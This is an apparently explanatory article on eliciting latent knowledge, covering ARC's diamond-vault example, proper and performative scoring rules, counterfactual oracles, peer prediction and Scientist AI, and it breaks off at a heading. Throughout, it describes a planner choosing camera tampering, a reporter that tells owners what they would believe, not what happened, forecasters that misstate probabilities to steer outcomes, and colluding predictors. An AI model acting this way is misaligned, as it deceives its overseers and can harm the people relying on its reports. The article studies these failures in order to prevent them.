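# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: Whether a Predictor Will Tell Humans What It Forecasts

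## The problem: a predictor, a camera and what the camera cannot show

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI safety research. Developers can train a model to forecast future observations, such as the next frames of a video. To forecast well, the model has to track the events behind those frames, including events that no camera records, but the people who rely on its forecasts see only the frames. The problem is how to train the model to answer questions about what the frames do not show, in line with what it has worked out and in terms people can understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, named the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes it, along with a series of possible solutions and why each might fail.

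### The vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. The vault has many sensors and actuators, which in the right combination can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system with two parts does it. The predictor takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. The planner runs many sequences through the predictor and chooses the one whose forecast video is rated best, either by humans or by a model that imitates their ratings.

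Some action sequences are short enough for a person to follow, but most are not. The owner can still check whether the last frames show a diamond on its pedestal, but that image can have several causes. The vault may have kept the thieves out, let them swap the diamond for a replica, or slid a photograph in front of the lens. Sensor tampering is the usual term for actions that make the sensors show a good outcome whatever has happened.

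The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted chance of ending with a good video, so it can choose to tamper with the camera even though most ways of operating the machinery don't involve the camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it considers 1,000 plans. Of these, 980 guard the diamond, but because the thieves are skilled, none of the 980 has more than a 95% predicted chance of ending with a good video. The other 20 put a photograph in front of the lens. A photograph looks the same whether or not the robbery succeeds, so each of these plans has a predicted chance of 99.9%, and the planner picks one of them.

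Only 2% of the plans are fakes, but the planner always chooses one because it searches all 1,000. If it looked at only 10 plans drawn at random, it would have about an 18% chance of finding a fake. With 100 plans the chance would be 88%, and with 500 the chance of missing all 20 fakes would be below one in a million. A better planner therefore makes the outcome worse, even though no forecast in the example is wrong. The fakes do have the 99.9% chance of a good video that the predictor gives them.

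The owner could install more cameras, but if a second camera exposes 18 of the 20 fakes, the planner will choose one of the remaining two. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, partly because sensors may fail against sufficiently complex plans and partly because people would have to keep adding them while their own system searches for plans that get past them. The owner could also decline to use a system whose plans nobody can follow, but Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems may be very effective, in which case somebody will build one.

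### A reporter, and two ways it can turn out

ARC's preferred remedy relies on the predictor having, in some sense, the information the owner lacks. The predictor forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. It could hardly get this right unless its computation reflected the photograph in front of the lens. The predictor's latent knowledge consists of facts like this, which it represents and uses but which the observations do not show.

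Christiano and colleagues list three signs that a neural network knows a fact, but don't formally define knowledge. The first is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact. The second is that this correlation is part of why the model predicts well. The third is that the model's output in the case at hand scores better than the same output would have if the fact had been otherwise. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the photograph whether or not it has subjective experience.

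To get at this knowledge, developers add a reporter, which is either a separate model or an extra part of the predictor. They train it to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. For each plan, the owner wants to ask only whether the diamond is still there. If the reporter answers "no" for all 20 fakes, the planner can discard them and choose the best of the other 980 plans. The predicted chance of a good video falls from 99.9% to 95%, but the vault actually guards the diamond. The owner doesn't need to understand how the tampering would have worked or how the predictor works.

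ARC wants the reporter to learn to be a direct translator, which answers according to what the predictor itself represents as true. It fears that the reporter will instead learn to be a human simulator, which answers what a human would believe after seeing the predicted observations. The two compare as follows when asked whether the diamond is still there.

| Camera | What happens | Final video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
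|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The diamond stays on its pedestal | A diamond on a pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Behind a photograph | A thief takes the diamond | A diamond on a pedestal | "No" | "Yes" |

They also agree about a clumsy theft in full view of a working camera, where both answer "no". People can check a reporter's answers only where they can tell what happened. The two reporters give the same answers in those cases, so training on human answers does not by itself select the direct translator. A human simulator does not rule out any of the 20 fakes. The owner is arguably worse off with it than with no reporter, because they have been given a reassuring answer.

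### Two models of one world

To describe what each reporter computes, Christiano and colleagues model the predictor's inner workings as a Bayes net, a graph in which each variable is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together these determine the probability of every possible combination of values across the graph. Inference means discarding the combinations that conflict with what has been observed and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

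Take a very small net for the owner, again with invented numbers. It has three nodes: whether a theft occurs, whether someone fakes the picture, and what the video shows. The owner thinks that a theft has a 20% chance and that one thief in a hundred could fake the picture. The video shows a diamond if there was no theft (probability 0.8) or if there was a theft with a faked picture (0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002). Having seen a diamond on the video, the owner puts the chance that it is gone at

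0.002 / (0.8 + 0.002) ≈ 0.0025,

or about one in 400. This is sound reasoning from what the owner has to go on.

The predictor's net is much larger and includes the action sequence and nodes for its effects on the machinery. Given one of the 20 fake plans, it assigns a probability near one to there being a photograph in front of the lens. The owner may have the same list of actions, but no node in the owner's net connects action number 4,117 with the camera.

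Both reporters end by filling in the owner's net, but they take different information from the predictor's net. The human simulator takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, then performs the owner's calculation and gets one in 400. The direct translator also takes the predictor's conclusions about everything else and converts them into the owner's terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with a node for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, and a human with one node for the diamond's location, whose possible values include "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and looks up which of the human's options covers that spot.

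That conversion is easy to state because the predictor and the human both have a concept of a diamond. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) deeper worry is an ontology mismatch, where the two describe the world with different basic concepts and there is no simple way to translate between them. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, describes learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty of the problem.

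Christiano and colleagues work through an exact case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead. Some patterns persist under these rules. One is the glider, a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps in the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal.

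Two different models could predict this world. One updates every cell by the rules. The other stores a list of objects and rules for how each kind behaves. If a glider is at position (4, 10) at step 30, the object model can immediately predict that it will be at (5, 11) at step 34. The cell model will get every cell right at step 34, but it has no variable for a glider, so it represents only cells turning on and off, not an object moving.

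To work out whether cell (4, 12) is alive at step 30, the object model has to expand "a glider at (4, 10)" into cells. Let the position mean the top-left corner of the three-by-three box around the glider, with coordinates that increase to the right and downwards. Suppose the glider is in the phase with one live cell in the middle of the top row, one at the right of the middle row and three along the bottom. The live cells are then (5, 10), (6, 11), (4, 12), (5, 12) and (6, 12), so the answer is yes. Four steps later they are (6, 11), (7, 12), (5, 13), (6, 13) and (7, 13), so the answer is no. Conversely, the cell model can answer a question about gliders only by comparing three-by-three blocks of cells with stored pictures. A glider passes through four shapes in each cycle and can travel in four directions, so the model needs sixteen pictures to recognise gliders alone.

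In ARC's version, the humans are at a greater disadvantage because they see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They infer objects from how these totals change, and use two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable", for whatever confuses them. The predictor assigns a probability to every full history of the grid that fits the totals so far. To estimate the probability that a glider is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have the glider's cells there at that time. The human simulator takes only the totals from each history and works out what a person who thinks in objects would conclude from them. The two answers differ whenever some other arrangement of cells produces the totals that people associate with a glider.

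A person could write out the glider's short dictionary, but the dictionary for "diamond" or "thief" may not be so simple. Christiano and colleagues use the example of a predictor that represents the world as atoms while people think in solid objects, though they doubt that real mismatches will look like this. They also consider a predictor that forecasts long-run events from principles of sociology unknown to us, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a disorderly mismatch, in which a human would not recognise the predictor's way of thinking as more abstract or less abstract than our own. In the large language models of 2021, they saw some internal structures that researchers could recognise and many that researchers could not. They leave open whether more work would be enough to make sense of the rest. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,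 an older AI safety organisation, had studied the matching problem for years under the name "ontology identification", and the ARC report credits them.

### Honest, truthful and clear

An answer is honest if it states what the system believes (for a predictor, what it represents as true) and truthful if it states what is actually true. An honest answer will be false whenever the predictor is mistaken. For example, if a thief uses a trick that the predictor has missed, the direct translator will answer that the diamond is still there. The human simulator's answers are often truthful, since what people believe after watching a video is usually right. ELK aims for honest answers because no method of questioning can extract a fact that the predictor does not have.

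Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the gap with a language model, whose basic training is to predict how a text continues. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, an early model answers that the mirror breaks, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The essay supposes that the advanced model would call this a superstition if asked whether it was true, so its first answer would not be a sign of ignorance. Its training rewarded likely continuations, and many texts about broken mirrors do continue with seven years of bad luck. Examples of right and wrong answers can push such a model towards better replies, but both "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true" fit the examples. A single mislabelled example will favour the second if the model can detect the error.

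Clarity is a separate requirement. A printout of every cell in the Game of Life would be honest and, if the predictor is right, truthful, but it would be useless to someone who wanted to know about gliders. ARC asks for clear answers only in terms of concepts people already have, and does not expect the reporter to teach them new ones. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between one and ten, and tiny machines in his brain cause him to say "seven". ARC would accept "it was random" as an explanation, because people have no better account of such choices anyway. Now suppose Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have recalled it. Saying that he learned the answer in school would be plainly wrong, because people do have a model of how someone comes to know a capital, and that model does not apply here. The reporter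 must avoid giving the ordinary explanation when it is false, but it need not describe the machine.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of a contest for solutions, limits the aim to honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. "Is the diamond in the room?" is straightforward if a thief has stolen the diamond, but not if someone has replaced its atoms one at a time over many years, because people would then disagree about the answer. Christiano and colleagues hope that this narrow version will be enough for safety. They reason that if AI systems can keep people alive, well and free to think, those people can leave the harder questions until they are wiser. They also reason that if it is unclear whether the humans in a predicted future are alive and well, something has already gone wrong in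 that future.

Readers pressed ARC on this limit in the comments on the forum copy of *ARC's first technical report*. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, replied that people need not be able to understand the theft itself, which might involve some unknown technology, as long as they can understand that the diamond is gone. Charlie Steiner objected that human judgements depend on the details of how humans model the world. On this view, whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on those models, and a system under pressure to find the odd cases will find them. A reply on ARC's behalf conceded that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but argued that it did not yet need one because every strategy so far fails on cases that nobody would call ambiguous. That is a fair reason to start with the unambiguous cases. Steiner's objection would matter again if somebody found a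 strategy that handled them, because a planner searches hardest where its score and its owner's wishes diverge.

### Builder and breaker

ARC tests ideas on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker that one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how the humans reason. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker must describe another world; otherwise the story stands as a counterexample and the builder needs a new strategy.

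In the opening round, the builder proposes to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets. The builder hopes that training will produce the direct translator, but the breaker points out that it could produce the human simulator instead. The strategy fails because the builder has no argument that training would produce one rather than the other.

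A counterexample has to meet three conditions. The model must understand the question, which it does if it can predict how people would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions about what their words mean. Its answer must be unambiguously wrong. And the model must know that the answer is wrong, as when it correctly predicts everything the camera will show because of a theft while the reporter answers that no theft took place. In a solution, the model with its reporter should predict about as well as the original, run in similar time, and take a similar amount of computation to train, since developers might otherwise skip the safer version.

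ARC rejects a strategy if it would fail in even one imaginable world, though its contest page says that these situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues still focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon after systems pass that level, with too little time to find another. Any method that relies on people detecting the system's false answers has this weakness, and the failure may be hard to study before it is close. Considering the worst case is also faster, because two researchers can rule out many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run an experiment on one.

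The standard can easily seem too strict. Engineers normally rank safety measures by how much each lowers the chance of an accident, and a measure that fails only in a peculiar world might rank very high. A second objection is that real neural networks are not Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues reply that a real predictor will probably do something like Bayes-net inference along with much else, and that it would be strange for a reporter to work on the messy system and fail on the tidy one. If anything, they expect messiness to make honest reporting harder.

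ARC describes two hopes that more optimistic researchers hold. One is that ordinary training will turn out to produce honest answers to hard questions. The other is that people will need to rely only on weaker systems, whose work they can check piece by piece, until those systems help solve the problem for stronger ones. ARC does not claim that either hope is false, but it prefers a plan that does not depend on them, especially if AI progresses quickly. It also argues that failed attempts are useful, because experimenters can learn from them what to measure and which strategies to try. When the report came out, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

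This is a good case for using the worst-case standard in research, but a weaker one for using it to decide what to deploy, because a counterexample shows that a strategy can fail but not how often it will. In the report's appendix on practice, Christiano and colleagues follow the engineer's rule. They write that if someone handed them a powerful AI system with little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters, using varied data and several of the strategies they had already found counterexamples to. They would treat a plan as suspect if even one of those reporters answered that someone had tampered with the camera.

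## A forecaster paid by a scoring rule: when honest reports pay and when they do not

Developers train the vault's predictor by comparing its forecasts with what the camera later shows and assigning each a loss, a number that is larger for worse forecasts. A well-chosen loss is enough to make honest forecasts score best on average. This works only for outcomes that somebody observes and that the forecast does not affect, and it does not make forecasts easy to understand.

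### Why the true probability costs least

Suppose a forecaster states a probability p that the video will show a diamond, then pays the square of its error: (1 − p)² if the diamond appears and p² if it does not. If the true chance is q, the average cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

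A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the reported probability p and the outcome, instead of the square of that distance. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 then has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting certainty, so exaggerating improves the expected score. The logarithmic rule, which sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers also use it as the loss for training large language models.

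These rules reward honesty directly and truthfulness only indirectly. A forecaster that wrongly believes an event has a 0.9 chance still expects to earn the most by reporting 0.9. Over many forecasts the mistake will lower its earnings, which gives it a reason to learn but not to misstate its current beliefs.

The second term, q(1 − q), is the penalty that remains even when the report is perfect. It is 0.25 when the event is a coin toss, 0.09 when the chance is 0.9 and zero when the event is certain. A forecaster who cannot affect the event cannot reduce this penalty, and most of the theory assumes that the forecaster has no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

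### Unobserved outcomes and unscored wording

Suppose we now ask the system whether the diamond itself will be in the vault. The plan under review puts a photograph in front of the lens, and the system represents the chance that the diamond stays as 0.05. If nobody ever opens the vault, there is no observed outcome to compare with the answer. Answers of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 all go unpenalised, so training cannot favour the honest answer, 0.05.

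*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training objectives in general. In its example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from station reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these readings, so the system may be able to infer it, but the developers have no record of sunshine and so can't score the system's answers about it. The paper also proves a limit on what feedback about behaviour can guarantee.

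If the owner opens the vault after one plan in a hundred, and nothing in the question reveals which one, the honest answer again has the lowest expected penalty. But a replica good enough to fool the owner would defeat the inspection. Developers could instead score the answer against the verdict of a person who has watched the video. If that person would say "still there" with probability 0.99, an answer of 0.99 has the lowest expected squared error. The rule is still proper, but it elicits an honest forecast of the verdict, which is the human simulator's answer.

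Conditioning a predictor on extra information runs into the same barrier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what people could safely do with a predictor if nobody solves ELK. It treats the process that gathers and filters a language model's training text as the model's camera. A user can condition on the camera showing a diamond in the vault, but not on a diamond being there.

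The loss also doesn't depend on how a forecaster represents or explains what it knows. If the cell model and the object model of the Game of Life give every future grid the same probability, they have the same loss, although only one has a variable for gliders. Developers could scramble a predictor's internal variables with a reversible code and unscramble them just before the output without changing the forecasts or the loss. If the scorer reads only the number p, the quality of any explanation attached to it doesn't affect the score.

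A language model's loss rewards it for assigning high probability to the words that came next in the training text, whether that text was clear or muddled. Language models are therefore not an exception, even though their forecasts are about words. Developers could add a separate reward for answers that readers find clear, but understanding an answer does not tell readers whether it matches what the predictor represents. A human simulator would also score well on clarity.

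### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far we have assumed that the forecaster's report doesn't affect the true chance of the event. But a forecast that people read can change that chance. A forecast of high inflation affects what consumers buy, and a forecast that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a forecast p of a bank run makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.6p. The only forecast that is still accurate after people have read it is 0.5, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.6p. The penalties under the squared-error rule are as follows.

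| Report | Real chance after people read it | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at the only honest report, p = 0.5. Reporting 0 or 1 misstates the chance by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the penalty, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the unavoidable part of the penalty from 0.25 to 0.16.

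A weaker influence produces a smaller misstatement. If the chance is 0.56 + 0.2p, the self-consistent report is 0.7, with an expected penalty of 0.210. The report with the lowest expected penalty is about 0.77, which makes the real chance about 0.71 and reduces the penalty to 0.207, so the forecaster still gains slightly by shading its report.

Oesterheld and colleagues study when a forecaster whose report influences the outcome can score better by reporting dishonestly. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, and any report that gives every outcome some probability, there is a world where that report is the only honest one but another report scores better. This can happen even when a change in the report changes the actual probability by a smaller amount. If the relation between the report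 and the actual probability is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth relations, then with probability one, no report that gives every outcome some probability is both honest and best-scoring.

They also bound how far the best-scoring report can be from the real chance. For a yes-or-no event under the squared-error rule, the gap is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from one half. In the milder example above, this limit is 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05, and the actual gap equals it. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear worlds, 948 of 1,000 runs finished. The mean straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the real probabilities, measured across all five outcomes, was 0.10, and the median was 0.076. These are toy worlds, so the figures are weak evidence about real markets or elections.

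For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the penalties become extremely uneven, so that a misstatement near two-thirds might be penalized vastly more than the same misstatement near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and add that a model trained under one might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, describes a simple class of rules that does discourage manipulation, in a model of yes-or-no forecasts that also includes audits.

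An honest forecaster may have more than one accurate forecast to choose from. In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run has three fixed points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the forecaster reports any of these, the real chance of a run will match the report. Under the squared-error rule, the expected penalties for the three reports are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The forecaster therefore does equally well by reporting 0.1 or 0.9, and worse by reporting 0.6.

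### Fitting the data or choosing the report

The forecaster in these examples compares possible reports by their effects. A system trained to fit data need not do this, and the two can arrive at opposite reports under the same loss.

In the earlier bank example, the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the forecast. If developers start with a forecast of 0.9, the real chance is 0.74. Retraining on what happened moves the forecast to 0.74, which lowers the real chance to 0.644. Further rounds move the forecast to 0.644, then about 0.59, then 0.55, approaching 0.5. Each round treats the outcomes as given and moves the forecast towards them, so the process ends at the honest report, which has the highest average loss of any possible report. Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary gradient training, which makes small adjustments to a model to lower its loss on each observed outcome,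 also leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. If there are several, the starting point determines which one the training reaches.

The result is different if training compares the total scores of different reports, including any change in score that comes from a report's effect on the world. Reinforcement learning can do this by trying reports and strengthening those that scored higher. A search over many training set-ups can also do this by keeping whichever scores best, even if each set-up only fits data. In the example, these methods move the report towards 0 or 1.

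Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes other ways the same behaviour could arise. A model might learn on its own to search over possible reports. Competition between companies could favour forecasters whose predictions come true, whatever the reason. Or a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly when developers deploy it where its forecasts affect what happens.

Hubinger and colleagues examine this last case for language models. Historical data contain no instance in which the new model's own forecast affected the outcome, and none in which it should have had an effect but did not. Training therefore gives the model no incentive either to account for its influence or to ignore it. However, the texts do include people reasoning about how their own forecasts will affect events, so the model may learn to reason this way.

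Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices for a trader who acts on its output. If it forecasts a fall, the trader sells and the price falls. People may make a forecast come true even if they dislike it, because each shareholder who hears of a coming fall is better off selling, though all would prefer a rise. The larger fear is that a model would favour forecasts that make the world easier to predict, which could include forecasts that lead to people's deaths, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible, but do not claim, that models will generally maximise accuracy in this way. They note that it would be dangerous even though accuracy sounds like a harmless goal.

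The conclusions about manipulation therefore assume that the system selects reports for their effects, or that training selects systems that do, but the conclusions about unobserved outcomes and unclear wording don't depend on this assumption. A model with no tendency to influence anything can still answer as a human simulator, because an answer that nobody can check does not affect its loss.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

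*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove the reward for influence from an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. In its counterfactual oracle design, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. When this happens, an automatic checker keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer only after that.

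The oracle is scored only on answers that are erased unread, so it does best by reporting what it actually expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies would make profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6, the oracle forecasts 6, and if that forecast is published, the company makes 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would still be correct after publication.

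Whether this matters depends on why people ask. Someone who wants a warning may be glad to learn what would happen if nobody heard it. But someone who needs to know what will happen after the forecast is announced, such as a central bank, gets the wrong number from this design. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of risk should be self-defeating. It also warns that an ordinary oracle that can choose its wording may pick the phrasing that makes its answer come true, and proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

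The design assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the checker and that the developers can specify the question completely. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they must run the trial when an erasure occurs. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, since the first oracle would then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased, which might be one in a hundred.

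Hubinger and colleagues raise a further difficulty with having a trained predictor forecast a world in which nobody reads its output. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, perhaps that a hostile AI system has taken control. The researchers would prefer people to commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. But the model may then infer that someone has tampered with the generator, and other AI systems may work out the unread forecast and act on it. The researchers conclude that the hypothetical world would have to contain no powerful AI systems.

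Asking only about the past avoids some of this, because a forecast cannot cause what has already happened. Even then, the model has the information that it exists, which may bias its account of the past towards a world that produces it. The Scientist AI proposal aims to make a predictor ignore its own effects altogether. None of these measures helps with the photograph in front of the lens, because the checker in the vault would also look through the camera.

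### Competing predictors

A decision-maker can also remove a forecast's influence on the outcome it predicts by asking what would happen under each possible action. The forecast affects events only through the action it leads to, so once the action is given, the forecaster has no further effect to exploit. But the forecaster can still influence which action the decision-maker takes.

Hudson recounts an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One action gives a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the decision-maker will take whichever looks better. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster that reports both probabilities honestly gets an average penalty of 0.69, because the decision-maker takes the better action. If it instead reports 0.2 for the better action and an honest 0.25 for the worse one, the decision-maker takes the worse action. The average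 penalty then falls to 0.56, because that action's outcome is easier to predict. The false report is never tested, since the decision-maker doesn't take the action it describes. Boeken and colleagues likewise find that conditioning makes the forecasting problem well posed, but that classical proper rules still fail to elicit correct forecasts.

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains nothing from making the outcome easier to predict, because that raises the others' scores too. Suppose both predictors have reported 0.2 for the better action. If one switches to the honest 0.5 and the decision-maker believes the more favourable report, the better action goes ahead. The honest predictor's expected loss is 0.69 and its rival's is 0.92, so the honest one comes out about 0.22 ahead. Hudson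 proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the predictors report honestly about it. In toy experiments, training on the competitive score also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

Alternatively, the decision-maker can take every action with some probability, so that any forecast might be tested. But people can rarely commit to taking terrible actions at random. Having predictors compete avoids that problem, but the main theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If two predictors have different evidence, an honest one could lose to a better-informed one, and the proof does not cover what either would then report. The predictors' scores always sum to zero, so predictors that aim only to maximize their own scores cannot raise their combined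 score by colluding. Two copies of one model that had learned some other common goal might still collude.

The competition also works only with outcomes the decision-maker can observe. If the vault's owner chooses between plans by the video each is predicted to produce, two honest rivals will agree that putting a photograph in front of the camera produces a good video.

### Rewarding agreement when there is no answer key

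Peer prediction is a way of paying for answers that nobody can check. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. It pays a respondent according to how well their report predicts the report of another, randomly chosen respondent (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026).

In another example with invented numbers, two inspectors examine the vault separately. Beforehand, each thinks the diamond is equally likely to be gone or present, and each inspection gives the right result 80% of the time. An inspector who finds the diamond gone should estimate the chance that the other also finds it gone as 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The scheme treats a report of "gone" as a forecast of 0.68 that the other will say "gone", treats "present" as a forecast of 0.32, and sets the penalty equal to the squared error. If the other inspector is honest, the average penalty is 0.22 for telling the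 truth and 0.35 for lying.

Honesty pays here because the inspectors' findings are linked through the diamond. Without that link, an inspector who always gave the same report would do at least as well as an honest one. Even with it, honesty is only one of several equilibria. If both inspectors always say "gone" without looking, each pays only 0.10, and neither gains by changing strategy alone.

Reports can also agree because of a shared error. If both inspectors watch the same screen, a photograph in front of the camera lens fools them both, and the scheme pays them for agreeing. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that models' reports are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. That assumption is too strong for models that have learned from similar texts, since two of them may have picked up the same false belief, such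 as a superstition about broken mirrors, without any communication.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, scores opinions and other answers that have no answer key. Each respondent gives an answer and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The scheme rewards answers that are more common than the group expected, and separately rewards accurate estimates. If 30% of respondents say "gone" when everyone estimated 15%, those who said "gone" gain. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so each expects the group to underestimate how common that opinion is.

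Prelec's argument requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and expect one another to be honest, though *Theorist Toolbox* mentions a later version for small groups. The score depends only on how often each answer appears, so nobody's payment would change if every respondent swapped the words "gone" and "present". A system could therefore earn the same score while using words in a way that its owner misreads. Researchers have nonetheless begun to apply the idea to language models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a truth-serum approach against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

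*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports the most detailed test of peer prediction in training. One model's answer is shown to a second model, called the expert, which predicts a third model's answer. The first model's answer is scored by how much it raises the log probability that the expert gives to the third model's answer. The expert can be far weaker than the models it helps to score.

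Researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and an expert with only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a pool of 37,079 in 85 fields, and the training did not use the correct answers. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model acting as a judge. In separate tests of scoring alone, such judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

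This is good evidence that a weak system can help correct a stronger one on questions whose answers the researchers could look up afterwards. The vault is a harder test because the convincing answer differs from the true one, and nobody can look up which is true. Qiu and colleagues give one reason for hope. A well-informed answer can help predict the mistakes of the less informed, while the reverse is harder. A reporter that described the photograph might thus help the expert predict that other reporters will say "present". But the expert could predict those answers at least as well from another reporter's plain "present".

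Their main theorem shows that if all the models share the same starting assumptions, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. If the assumptions differ, honesty is still approximately stable when the pool of models is large and varied. Both results concern one model that deviates while the rest answer honestly, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. The theorem also takes each model's own answer as given and covers only whether the model will report it. Without colluding, several human simulators would all answer that the diamond is still there and would score well for agreeing.

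## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no stake in its answers

A photograph in front of the vault's camera can defeat the scoring schemes above. Another approach is to build a system that treats the hidden fact as an unknown cause of what it has observed, and to ask it how probable that cause is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, later founded LawZero, an organisation that develops the design.

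The proposal responds to two ways language models can pick up unintended goals. A model that learns to continue human text learns to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes deceive. Developers then train it to give answers that users like, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes sycophancy to this second stage. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into the ability to act on the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while keeping the third.

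### Theories, and answers averaged over them

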